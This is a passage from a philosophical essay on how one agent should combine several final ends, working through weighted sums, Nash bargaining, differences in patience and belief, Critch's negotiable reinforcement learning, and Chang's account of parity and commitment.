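In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, drew on Garrabrant's argument to criticise weighted sums. He imagines two agents who each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and who want to merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If the weights differ, the agent with the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care how the cake is divided, so the slightest consideration could lead it to give all the cake to one of them. They could toss a coin to decide who gets the larger weight, but the loser would then have a strong incentive to back out. Ngo concludes that a weighted sum cannot protect each party's interests separately after the merger.

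One reply is that agents with these preferences shouldn't mind. Suppose each is equally likely to be the one who is cheaper to supply with cake. If that agent always gets all the cake, each expects more than from an even split, and neither is averse to the risk of getting nothing.

A more general reply is that the parties should want an efficient merger, because otherwise a different one would be better for both. Any efficient merger is a point on their Pareto frontier, and every such point maximises some weighted sum. The right weights are enough to select the point they want where the frontier is curved, but where it is flat they may also need to toss a coin before the merged agent maximises a sum. On this view, Ngo's example shows only that the parties have to choose their weights carefully and may have to toss a coin.

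Ngo replies that such a merger assumes the parties trust each other. Each can generally find out the other's utilities only by asking, so each has a reason to lie. A party that learns it will get no more cake also has a reason to leave. He compares the merger to a marriage in which one spouse makes all the decisions and gives full weight to the other's interests. The couple might avoid every inconsistency, but few people would accept this arrangement, because nothing would force the spouse in charge to keep giving the other's interests full weight. They would rather each keep some power and put up with some waste. Ngo therefore wants agents to choose procedures that each party does best by following honestly. In the best-known example, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece.

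This argument is persuasive about couples, companies and countries, but it is hard to see how it applies to Ana's ends. They don't report their utilities to her, so they can't lie about them, and neither can seize control of her and then break a promise to the other. She could break a promise to herself, but that would be a conflict between Ana now and Ana later, as when ends differ in patience. Ngo suspects that minds contain parts that learn to win conflicts with each other. If he is right, a rule that such parts can't manipulate would be useful even within one person. But treating ends as a committee doesn't show that minds have such parts, which is a claim about psychology.

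Ngo has also worked on a way to combine agents that does use a weighted sum. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) models an agent as a probability distribution that gives more probability to the outcomes the agent favours. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. The paper combines agents by logarithmic pooling, which raises each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of the agent's weight, multiplies the results across agents and rescales the products to add up to 1. This is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the agents' utilities for each outcome and turning the sums back into probabilities. It differs from the Nash solution, which takes the logarithm of a party's expected gain.

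An agent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Suppose Ana's music gives 1 per cent probability to staying home, 80 per cent to dividing her time and 19 per cent to moving away, while her brother's welfare gives them 19, 80 and 1 per cent. With equal weights, the pool gives about 90 per cent to dividing her time and 5 per cent to each of the others. Each end's expected utility rises from about −0.54 to −0.51, because the pool concentrates on the option that is most probable under both. A simple average of the two distributions would lower each end's expected utility to about −0.81.

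Lee and colleagues prove that every member can gain strictly in this way only when there are at least three outcomes, and never when the agents average their probabilities. For some sets of agents, no positive weights make every member better off. A combination can also benefit an agent without benefiting that agent's subagents. Lee and colleagues are mainly interested in neural networks such as language models, which learn by raising the logarithm of the probability they give to their training data. The theory shows when a combination can benefit all its members, but it doesn't determine the weights for an agent like Ana.

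### Can an agent be unfair to one of its ends?

Garrabrant's argument resembles an objection that the economist Peter Diamond made to Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that only one of them can have. Tossing a coin for it seems better than giving it to one of them outright, because the toss gives each a chance. But if society is indifferent between the two recipients, independence requires it to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the thing to either person outright. Diamond concluded that independence is too strong a requirement for society, because it doesn't let society prefer the toss for being a fairer procedure.

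This objection is powerful when the parties are people. Even the loser of a fair toss has had a chance, and someone who never had one can complain. But Ana's music has no claim on her. If she neglects it, she may regret this, but she hasn't treated anyone else unfairly.

Ana's brother is a person, so he may have a claim to her help. That claim would be against Ana, not her music, and he would have it even if his welfare were not one of her final ends. It might give her a reason to stay home, but not a reason to give her music a fair chance against him.

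Ana may want balance, but the Nash solution is a poor way to get it. It treats commuting to the distant orchestra and a coin toss between staying and moving as equally good, since both are worth (50, 25). If she wants some of each in her life, she can add balance to her list of ends, then respect independence and use a weighted sum. Fairness gives groups a reason to violate independence, but that reason doesn't apply to one person's ends unless those ends are more like people than they seem.

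### Bargaining once and keeping the weights

Ana could also combine the two families of rule by bargaining once, over a policy for her whole life, and then making every later choice with the weights that match the result. If she has a probability for each set of options she might face, each policy has an expected score for each end, and the Nash solution can select a policy from the frontier. The value of r that matches this policy is the gain for her music divided by the gain for her brother's welfare.

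This solves Jenny's problem. When she bargains over both choices together, each theory gains 19 units over the disagreement point, so the matching weights are equal. With equal weights, she can make each choice separately and still get (9, 9).

It also gives Ana a consistent way to choose between the two jobs. With an even chance of going abroad, the Nash solution is (70, 25), so r is 70/25, or 2.8. Suppose she then learns she isn't going. If she bargained again, she would take the full-time job. But if she keeps r at 2.8, the full-time job is worth 60 + 2.8 × 40 = 172 and the part-time job is worth 40 + 2.8 × 50 = 180, so she takes the part-time job as planned. Garrabrant's couple also keep to their agreement, but fixed weights let Ana do so without violating independence.

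Wei Dai questioned the point of this procedure in the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*. An agent has to find the compromise before she can find the weights, and she could then simply carry it out, since the sum would only give her the same answer. This is right if the original plan covers everything, but Ana's plan for her life won't mention every rehearsal. If an extra one would gain her music 3 units and cost her brother 1, she can compare 3 with 2.8 and accept, without bargaining over her whole life again. This is reasonable for small choices, which hardly affect the frontier, but not for a life-changing opportunity she never considered, because the old weights came from a set of options that didn't include it.

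The weights also depend on what she believed when she bargained. The next table shows how they change with the probability she gives to going abroad.

| Chance of going abroad | Nash solution | Matching r | Job if she isn't sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (60, 40) | 1.5 | Full-time |
| 10% | (64, 36) | 1.8 | Full-time |
| 30% | (64, 32) | 2 | Full-time with a 3 in 7 chance, otherwise part-time |
| 50% | (70, 25) | 2.8 | Part-time |

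In the third row, the weights alone don't determine her choice. When r is 2, the jobs tie, so she also has to remember the lottery in her plan.

Ana's two utility functions are the same in every row. Only her estimate of a decision by her orchestra's managers has changed. Yet she would use a different rate of exchange between her ends for the rest of her life, even in choices unrelated to the orchestra. An addendum to the essay acknowledges the difficulty and leaves open whether an agent should use her current beliefs or her earlier ones. If Ana bargains the day before she learns that she isn't going abroad, she fixes r at 2.8 and takes the part-time job, but if she bargains the day after, she fixes it at 1.5 and takes the full-time job. In either case, she can choose consistently from then on.

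## What happens when the ends differ in patience or in beliefs?

Fixed weights keep Ana consistent only if the same discount rate and probabilities apply to all her ends. Otherwise, a weighted sum can lead an agent to abandon her plans or reject an arrangement that every party prefers.

### One day of play

Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the value of a benefit one period away as a fraction of its value now. With a daily factor of 0.9, a benefit counts for 90 per cent of its full value if it comes tomorrow and 81 per cent if it comes the day after.

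Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent who must work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares much less about future play than about play today. A day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, because the benefits of work come later anyway. The agent gives the two ends equal weight and adds their values.

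| Plan | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + … | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. From today's point of view, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, play is worth 0.5 again and work only 0.3. If the agent replans each day with the same weights, she keeps putting work off, so she plays forever and gets the worst result in the table.

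Neither end would cause this on its own, since an agent who cared only about work or only about play would always choose that activity. Foresight doesn't help much, because even if the agent expects to play tomorrow whatever she does today, playing today is still worth 0.5 and working only 0.3.

### Why no fixed weights will do

Pitis proves that the problem is general. He keeps Harsanyi's premises, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference, and adds dynamic consistency, which means that the agent ranks tomorrow's plans today as she will rank them tomorrow. Each end's preferences must also be dynamically consistent. The rule for combining the ends must work whatever their preferences are, including their discount factors, and every end must make some difference to the result. No rule meets all these conditions if preferences about the future, or the rewards that represent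 them in reinforcement learning, ignore the past.

The procrastinator's case, with two plans that start tomorrow, shows why. Judged tomorrow, one plan is better by P for play and W for work, so the total difference is P + W. Judged today, each end discounts its own part, so the difference is 0.5P + 0.9W. Dynamic consistency requires today's difference to be tomorrow's difference multiplied by a single overall discount factor. That factor has to be 0.5 if the plans are equally good for work and 0.9 if they are equally good for play, so no single factor works for every pair of plans.

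There is no conflict if the ends have the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate could extend Harsanyi's theorem to sequences of decisions partly because all the reward functions in their model share a discount factor. Pitis asks whether there is an objectively correct discount factor that an agent could apply to every end, which would remove the conflict, but he leaves the question open.

### Letting the weights change

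Pitis's way out is to let the past matter. After each day, the agent multiplies each end's weight by that end's discount factor.

| Day | Weight of play | Weight of work | Weighted value of playing | Weighted value of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

She now plays on the first day and works from then on, as she planned. The method only requires her to remember one extra number for each end. It doesn't determine how quickly she should discount the future overall, since multiplying both weights by the same number would change none of these choices. Pitis regards the overall rate as a further normative question.

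The drawback is that her preferences on the first day govern the rest of her life, even though on the hundredth day she may want to play as much as she did on the first. Play's weight relative to work's falls by four-ninths each day, and after ten days it is less than 0.3 per cent. A larger starting weight only delays this. If play began with ten times the weight of work, she would play for five days and then never again.

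The starting date is also arbitrary. If she had adopted the rule a week later, she would have taken her one day of play then. Ana's bargain had a similar problem, because its weights depended on whether she made it before or after hearing from her orchestra.

The agent still has a good reason not to play forever. Judged from any day, always working is worth 3.00 and always playing only 1.00. So she should stop procrastinating even if she thinks her earlier preferences have no authority over her now. The remaining dispute is over how much play a better plan should include, and when.

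Pitis suggests two compromises. The agent could reset the weights at regular intervals, so each plan binds her only for a limited time. Or she could let the influence of past plans fade by mixing the weights she inherited with the weights she would choose afresh. He tests the second method on an agent who, over ten days, gradually stops wanting to play now and comes to want a day of play every ten days.

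| Share of inherited weight she keeps each day | What she does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 90% | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| All | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

Keeping 90 per cent preserves most of the value of the original plan and lets her act on her new preference later. But Pitis's axioms don't determine the percentage, so she has to choose it herself. This again raises Pettigrew's question of how much weight past selves deserve.

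### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Economists had already found a similar conflict in groups. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv 2011) considers people who share a stream of consumption but differ in patience. In its example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. Their discounted utilities add up to 20 if they take the 10 today and 19.5 if they wait, so they take the 10. If both dates are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

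Present bias means being less patient about a delay that starts now than about the same delay in the future. Jackson and Yariv prove that a weighted sum is always present-biased if at least two members with different discount factors have positive weight. The further away the dates are, the more the most patient member dominates the sum. If members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group values a benefit t periods away at 1/(1 + t) of its immediate value. This is hyperbolic discounting, a formula that economists and psychologists often use to describe human impatience.

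Their main theorem covers other rules as well as sums. Suppose a collective utility function is smooth, time-consistent in their sense, and respects unanimity, meaning that the group prefers one stream to another whenever all its members do. Then it must use the discount factor of one particular member. If no two members share a discount factor, that member is a dictator.

Averaging the members' discount factors can favor an option that every member ranks lower. Suppose one member has a discount factor of 0 and another a factor of 1, and they compare two streams over three periods.

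| Discount factor | Value of (10, 10, 10) | Value of (11, 4, 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Average, 0.5 | 17.5 | 17 |

Both members prefer the second stream, because it gives the impatient member more now and the patient member more in total. An agent who used the average would choose the first.

Jackson and Yariv apply the theorem to several motives within one person. They think it may explain why people often reverse their choices over time. They cite an experiment by Ainslie and Haslam in which most people preferred a cheque for $100 today to one for $200 in two years, but preferred $200 in eight years to $100 in six. A person with a patient motive and an impatient one could choose this way, but so could someone with a single motive who is unsure how likely a delayed reward is to arrive. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that people have several motives.

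The theorem assumes that every member gains from more of the same good, and that members disagree only about its timing and how much each amount is worth. Ana's savings fit this if a larger budget in any year would help both her music and her brother. The theorem doesn't cover a choice between practising and phoning him, where one end gains at the other's expense, but Pitis's theorem does.

### Consistency or a fresh start each day

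Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency asks for too much. They separate three properties:

- Time consistency: after carrying out the first step of a plan she preferred, the agent still prefers the rest of it.
- Time invariance: she ranks future plans in the same way whatever the date.
- Stationarity: at any one date, her ranking of two plans doesn't change if she puts the same extra day in front of both.

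Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's theorem shows that if a group's members differ in patience, its preferences can't be stationary unless one member is a dictator. A group without a dictator must therefore give up either consistency or invariance, and Jackson and Yariv assume that it keeps invariance. The procrastinator also keeps invariance, because she judges every day as if it were the first.

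Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum is time-consistent if each member's weight shrinks in line with that member's discount factor. Pitis later proposed the same rule for agents with several objectives. The rule is equivalent to keeping the weights fixed and always judging the whole of life from the same starting date.

The distinction also affects what experiments can show. Jackson and Yariv asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that the planners made only one-off choices. To test whether people keep to their plans, experimenters must carry out the first step and then ask them again. The results show that the planners' preferences were not stationary, as one would expect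 of planners who take differences in patience into account.

Millner and Heal defend consistency with the example of Ada and Bertha, twins who inherit a fortune at 60, which a planner divides equally between them. Ten years later, Ada has spent much of her share and Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past and divide what is left equally, taking money from Bertha to give to Ada. Most people would find this unfair.

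That verdict doesn't carry over easily to ends. Bertha can complain because she saved while Ada enjoyed herself, but the procrastinator's concern for work has sacrificed nothing and so has no complaint against play. Whether she should count from a fixed starting date depends on what she values about play. If she wants a life with some play in it, the play she has already had should count, and a fixed date makes sense. If she wants to play today, whatever day it is, past play doesn't satisfy that desire, and a rule that counts from the first day will gradually stop giving weight to an end she still has.

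### Betting on the colour of a cake

Jackson and Yariv note that discount factors behave mathematically much like probabilities. A discount factor weights dates in the way that a probability weights possible states of the world. Differences in belief also cause problems for weighted sums.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Its proof compares lotteries and coin tosses, and parties who disagree about the odds are not evaluating the same lottery. Critch (2017) shows in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* how the theorem can then fail. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green.

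If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if the cake looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each is 90% sure of getting the whole cake, which is worth 30, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers this arrangement to splitting. But with equal weights, its total utility is 30 whatever the colour, while splitting gives 40, so an equally weighted sum favours splitting whatever the probability of red.

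Unequal weights don't solve the problem. If the robot keeps the same weights after it sees the cake, the colour gives it no reason to favour either person. Critch proves that every policy with fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one of the two people, by that person's own expectations. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the bet to one about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, where the answer decides who gets the money even if it is irrelevant to everything else the two people do.

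### How the weights follow the predictions

Critch's theorem describes every efficient policy for parties with different beliefs. The policy must use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that party. It must also give each party a current weight equal to

starting weight × the probability the party gave to what the agent has observed.

This is because the parties choose the policy before the robot observes anything. Each party's expected utility is then a sum over possible observations, with each term multiplied by the probability that party gives the observation. When the robot acts on an observation, those probabilities still multiply the parties' utilities. If everyone gave the observation the same probability, the ratio of the weights stays the same, and the rule becomes Harsanyi's fixed sum.

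Suppose the robot observes the weather instead of the cake's colour, and Alice and Bob start with weights of a half each. Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio is 1 to 4. A second rainy day with the same forecasts would make the ratio 16 to 1.

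After one rainy day, giving Alice the whole cake has a weighted value of 0.4 × 30 = 12, and splitting it has a value of 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 10, so Alice gets all of it. A smaller disagreement would also change the weights, but not necessarily the decision. If their probabilities for rain had been 0.6 and 0.4, splitting the cake would still have had the higher value, 10 to 9.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule with a simulated agent that moves across a grid. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves fail. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move raised the first party's weight relative to the other's by a quarter. After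 eight successful moves in a row, that relative weight had risen about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves can fail, the first move failed. Because the first party had thought this impossible, it lost all its weight and could never regain any.

The losing party's expectations fell sharply once it could tell that the agent would not pursue its goal. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that such a party may be tempted to end the cooperation.

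The policy is also efficient only according to the parties' own beliefs. If the cake is in fact equally likely to look red or green, the bet gives each party an average utility of 15, while splitting the cake would give each 20. Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Pitis points out that the result can be worse for the group when the agent has better information than its members do, and suggests trying to unify the probabilities instead. If the agent uses its own probabilities for everyone, Harsanyi's theorem applies again.

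### Do ends have beliefs?

Ends can differ in patience. Ana might want her brother to be well in ten years as much as she wants him to be well now, but want to play music mainly today. Her ends don't have beliefs of their own, so she can use her own probabilities when she considers each of them. A single agent with coherent beliefs therefore has the shared probabilities that are so hard to find in a group.

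Many people's beliefs are less coherent than that. Ana might give herself an 80 per cent chance of passing an audition when she is thinking about her music, and a 20 per cent chance when she is worrying about her brother. She could treat these two states of mind as parties that disagree. Suppose r, the rate of exchange between her ends, starts at 2, so that she would divide her time. If she passes, Critch's rule multiplies the weight of music by 0.8 and her brother's weight by 0.2. This lowers r to 0.5, and if her three options are still worth the same, she moves away.

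Critch suggests something like this may happen in people. A person might have several outlooks, each with its own beliefs about how the world works and its own values. As one outlook's predictions came true, she would give its values more weight, and this might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question. He admits this interpretation is a bit unnatural, because it treats evidence about how the world is as evidence about how it ought to be.

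It might describe how some people change their minds, but it is a poor rule for Ana. Passing the audition may improve her prospects if she moves, so she has reason to update her estimate of how good moving would be for her music. But passing is not evidence about how much her brother matters. If she notices that her forecast depends on which end she is thinking about, she should settle on one forecast and leave r at 2.

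## Does rationality fix the rule, or is the resulting goal arbitrary?

If r was already 2, Ana can leave it there, but someone could still ask why it was 2 and not 1, which would have sent her away to make music. Rationality might require her to use a weighted sum without determining the weights. Something else might determine them, such as how much she already cares about each end or how much each end is really worth. If nothing does, her resulting goal is at least partly arbitrary.

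### Weights as a report of what the agent cares about

One view is that Ana adds nothing arbitrary when she combines her ends. Structural rationality requires her preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and to respect her ends, so by Harsanyi's theorem she maximises a weighted sum. The weights reflect how much she already cares about each end, so setting r at 3 is no more arbitrary than preferring the cello to the trumpet.

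The argument for the form of the rule depends on its premises. Independence is easier to defend for one person's ends than for a group's, but completeness is harder. The theorem also doesn't supply the weights. In the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, one commenter imagines two people who pool their money for a lottery ticket that could win them a koala, a lemur or a macaw. The theorem allows them to weight their preferences by how much each of them paid, give all the weight to the one with better taste in animals, or favour whoever is better at arm wrestling.

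The view works well when Ana's attitudes are definite. Her decisions about the tour and the weekend job put r between 3 and 3⅓, and in using a value in that range she would only be reporting what she cares about. But suppose she is confident only that r is between 1 and 3. If she picked an exact value, she would no longer be only reporting what she cares about, and her choice would affect what she does, since she moves away if r is below 1.5 and divides her time if it is above.

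Ana's choice may not reveal the value of r. Levi thinks a person can act without resolving her conflict, so he rejects the inference that if Ana moves away, r must have been at most 1.5. She might move away because the deadline arrived and she had to do something. An observer who inferred a low r would then expect her to put music first in other choices too, and could easily be wrong.

Levi compares the problem to assigning probabilities with little evidence. Some Bayesians allow any coherent set of probabilities, which he considers arbitrary. Others, following Harold Jeffreys and Rudolf Carnap, look for objective principles that would determine the numbers, but he thinks these principles usually turn out to be inconsistent or obscure. He sides with statisticians such as Jerzy Neyman and Abraham Wald, who declined to assign probabilities without grounds and looked for other ways to decide.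 By the same reasoning, if Ana invents an exact r to complete her utility function, being coherent doesn't make that r a description of how she values her ends.

An agent can report her weights accurately and still want to change them. Pettigrew agrees with much of this first view. Many philosophers follow David Hume in thinking that we can't criticise a person's values as irrational, and Pettigrew finds that we can rarely criticise the weights she gives her different selves on that ground either. But he complains that decision theorists usually assume a person's utilities are already as she would like them to be. He thinks they should also help her set and improve these utilities, by describing considerations that she may find relevant even though rationality doesn't oblige her to act on them. So she can reflect on which weights to adopt, rather than simply inventing them, even where rationality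 doesn't require particular ones.

### Ends that differ in real worth

Suppose Ana cared as much about a tidy desk as about her brother. If weights only measure how much she cares about each end, she has made no mistake. Many people would say she has, because her brother's welfare matters more than a desk.

Derek Parfit argued that preferences can be mistaken in this way. His best-known example is a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. His preferences may be coherent, but Parfit thought them irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. Ruth Chang (2022) uses Parfit's notion of a reason to explain substantive rationality.

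If there are reasons of this kind for caring about one end more than another, r can be correct or incorrect. The weights would then express the kind of comparative judgement that John Broome finds in Harsanyi's theorem. This would also explain why Ana deliberates about her brother instead of just checking how she feels.

Pettigrew rejects the most ambitious version, on which there is a single correct utility function for everyone, because he thinks it requires an implausibly strong belief in objective value. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, points out that some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street, while others have most reason to teach or to take up scuba diving. Someone who believes in real comparative worth can explain part of this, since reasons may depend on a person's talents and relationships. Ana, for example, has a reason to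 favour her brother that a stranger lacks. But if she had an equally gifted sister who loved him just as much, it seems that one of them could move away and the other stay without either making a mistake.

Belief in real comparative worth doesn't require exact comparisons. Parfit held that many values are only imprecisely comparable, and Broome argued that it can be indeterminate which of two options is better. Suppose the worth of Ana's ends puts r somewhere between 1 and 3, and nothing more exact is true. She then has a reason not to stay home, because dividing her time is better at every value below 4. But between dividing her time and moving away, her reasons don't favor either. Substantive rationality would therefore eliminate one of her three options, while coherence alone can't eliminate any.

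### When reasons run out

If r has an exact value, Ana only has to do the arithmetic. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that, in rational choice theory generally, if the aim is to maximise some value, a choice can be difficult only to calculate. That is hard to reconcile with how people experience a clash between things they love.

Chang offers an explanation in *Hard Choices* (2017), an article that shares its title with Levi's book. A diner finds neither lemon sorbet nor apple pie tastier than the other. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but still not tastier than the sorbet, so the two weren't equally tasty to begin with.

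Chang considers several other explanations of the diner's difficulty. Ignorance is unlikely, because the diner is the authority on what tastes better to her. If the improvement is too small for her to notice, the cook can add more cream and some cinnamon. The lack of a common unit doesn't explain the difficulty either, since a lifetime's achievement clearly adds more to a life than a slice of pie does, even though no unit measures both. Chang concludes that options can be on a par, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Two essays that deserve the same grade may be on a par if one is original but undeveloped and the other is solid but derivative.

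No single value of r can represent parity. Suppose that moving away and dividing her time are on a par for Ana. The two options tie when r is 1.5, but one extra unit of music would then make moving away better. At any other value of r, one option is already better. If Chang is right, Ana can be fully rational without complete preferences, and so without maximising a weighted sum, whatever its weights.

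Broome instead takes the comparison to be indeterminate. Chang objects that Ana could then rationally settle the matter however she liked, so this view leaves out what makes the choice hard. The objection isn't decisive. Ana may find the choice hard because she will lose something important whatever she does, even if no fact determines which loss is worse.

### Committing and picking

Chang thinks a person whose reasons have run out can create a new one. If Ana commits herself to her music, as people commit to a partner or a cause, she gives herself a reason to move away that she didn't have before. Unlike a promise, her commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and she can withdraw it a moment later. She could instead drift into an option because it is easy or would please her parents. Chang considers drifting rational too, but thinks committing makes Ana the author of her reasons.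 The reasons she already has limit her either way, so she couldn't make her desk more important than her brother by an act of will.

It is hard to say what guides the commitment. If Ana has a reason to commit to music rather than to her brother, her reasons hadn't run out. If she has none, she seems to have chosen an end without a reason and then stood by it. Chang replies that without the power to create reasons, we would only discover our reasons and obey them. She also cites evidence that the brain works differently when people decide from within than when they follow external reasons. This is evidence of two processes, but not that either one creates reasons.

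Selecting without a reason may be less worrying than it sounds. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* describes a distinction that Ullmann-Margalit drew with the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser: people choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when they are indifferent between the options. In Ullmann-Margalit's example, someone wants a sweet from a bowl of identical ones. They can take any of them, and it would be silly to go without just because they have no reason to prefer a particular one.

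Ana isn't indifferent in this sense, since a small improvement to one option wouldn't settle the matter. *The Concept of Picking* uses a broader definition that fits her, on which a person picks whenever her reasons don't single out an option and some process unrelated to reasons selects one. The article argues that picking is as desirable as choosing in the right circumstances but needs a different kind of justification. Ana couldn't justify moving away as better than dividing her time, but she could point out that no available option was better than moving away and that more thought was unlikely to help.

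Ullmann-Margalit treated some big decisions separately because they change the chooser's utilities. Suppose r is now 2 and will stay there if Ana divides her time, but will fall to 1 if she moves away and becomes absorbed in her music. She will look back and think she was right either way, by 120 to 100 if she divides her time and by 100 to 80 if she moves, so her later contentment can't show which choice was correct. Pettigrew describes the opposite case. Cheragh has an idea for a novel that would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had.

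Ana also has to decide whether to choose an option each time or to pick a value of r and keep to it. Suppose r is between 1 and 3. Moving away instead of dividing her time makes sense only if r is at most 1.5, while giving up 25 units of music to raise her brother's welfare by 10 makes sense only if r is at least 2.5. No single value supports both decisions, so making one and later the other is wasteful, like moving away for one decade and staying home for the next.

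This gives her a reason to keep to one value even if she has no reason to prefer it to others in the range. Levi would resist this, because he denies that the need to act justifies settling a question without grounds. He takes Arrow's theorem as support. In his reading, Arrow's conditions exclude every way of resolving the conflict between citizens, and the contradiction arises only because Arrow also requires society to resolve it. But Levi also objects to conditions that would prevent anyone from ever resolving a conflict. Ana can follow him and still avoid the waste if she remembers what she has done. After moving away at a rate of 1.5, she can refuse any later trade that makes sense only at a higher rate. Her past choices then narrow the range of r, although none of them was evidence of its true value.

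### Could the ends choose the rule?

If Ana has no reason to prefer one rule, she might choose between them by how well each serves her ends. Her music does best under the unweighted sum, and her brother under the egalitarian rule.

| Rule | Outcome | Rank for music | Rank for her brother | Result when applied to the four outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | (100, 0) | 1 | 4 | (100, 0) |
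| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (57.1, 28.6) | 2 | 3 | (62.5, 25) |
| Nash | (50, 33.3) | 3 | 2 | (50, 33.3) |
| Egalitarian | (40, 40) | 4 | 1 | (40, 40) |

The two ends rank the rules in opposite orders, just as they ranked her original options, so they also conflict over which rule to use. Asking which rule selects its own outcome doesn't settle the choice, because the sum, the Nash solution and the egalitarian rule all do. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to the four outcomes and all the lotteries over them, with the disagreement point still at (0, 0).

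The Kalai–Smorodinsky result changes because none of the four rules has Ana stay home, so the most her brother could gain is 40 instead of 50. The most her music could gain is still 100. Giving each end the same fraction of its maximum yields (62.5, 25). If Ana replaces the old Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome with this one and repeats the test, the maximums don't change and she gets the same four results. Adding more levels therefore doesn't bring the rules any closer together.

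The test also provides less independent evidence than it seems to. A rule that satisfies contraction consistency must select its own outcome again, because the four outcomes and their lotteries form a smaller set that still contains it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails because it violates that condition, as its defenders accept. Some rules don't give a definite answer. The four outcomes lie on a straight line, so a sum that scales both ends to equal ranges gives them all the same total. De Clippel and Eliaz's rule, which uses only rankings, ties the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes.

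The result also depends on which rules Ana considers. Suppose she considers only the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, because they don't depend on her units. If she applies both rules to lotteries over the two outcomes they selected, the Nash solution stays at (50, 33.3), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (53.3, 31.1). If she repeats this with the new pair of outcomes, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (51.6, 32.3), and it gets closer to the Nash solution with each further repetition.

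Game theorists study choices like this as meta-bargaining, in which the parties bargain over which solution to use. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), van Damme has each party name a solution. If the two solutions disagree, neither party may receive more than the solution it named would give it. This removes some feasible points, and the parties apply the same two solutions to the rest. A party that names the Nash solution never has to lower its claim, because the Nash point remains feasible. In *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (2002), Trockel reached a similar result with a procedure that lets any number of parties name any bargaining solution.

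These results favour the Nash solution only if Ana accepts the procedure. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's procedure can lead to a wasteful outcome, and proposed a modified version that supports the same conclusions. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* found undesirable properties in both van Damme's procedure and a rival one. Some procedures favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. Ana would again need a rule to choose between procedures. The argument also applies to parties that name solutions strategically to get as much as they can, which Ana's ends don't do.

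### The regress

Plant discusses a related regress in moral uncertainty. A person who is unsure which moral theory is true needs a method for acting under that uncertainty, but she may also be unsure which method is right. Plant isn't sure that internal bargaining helps. By definition, each subagent is certain of its own theory, so the question of method doesn't arise for it. But the whole person may still divide her credence between bargaining, maximising expected value and following the theory she finds most probable. In Plant's comparison of these methods, maximising expected value avoids the regress, following the most probable theory doesn't, and bargaining gets a question mark.

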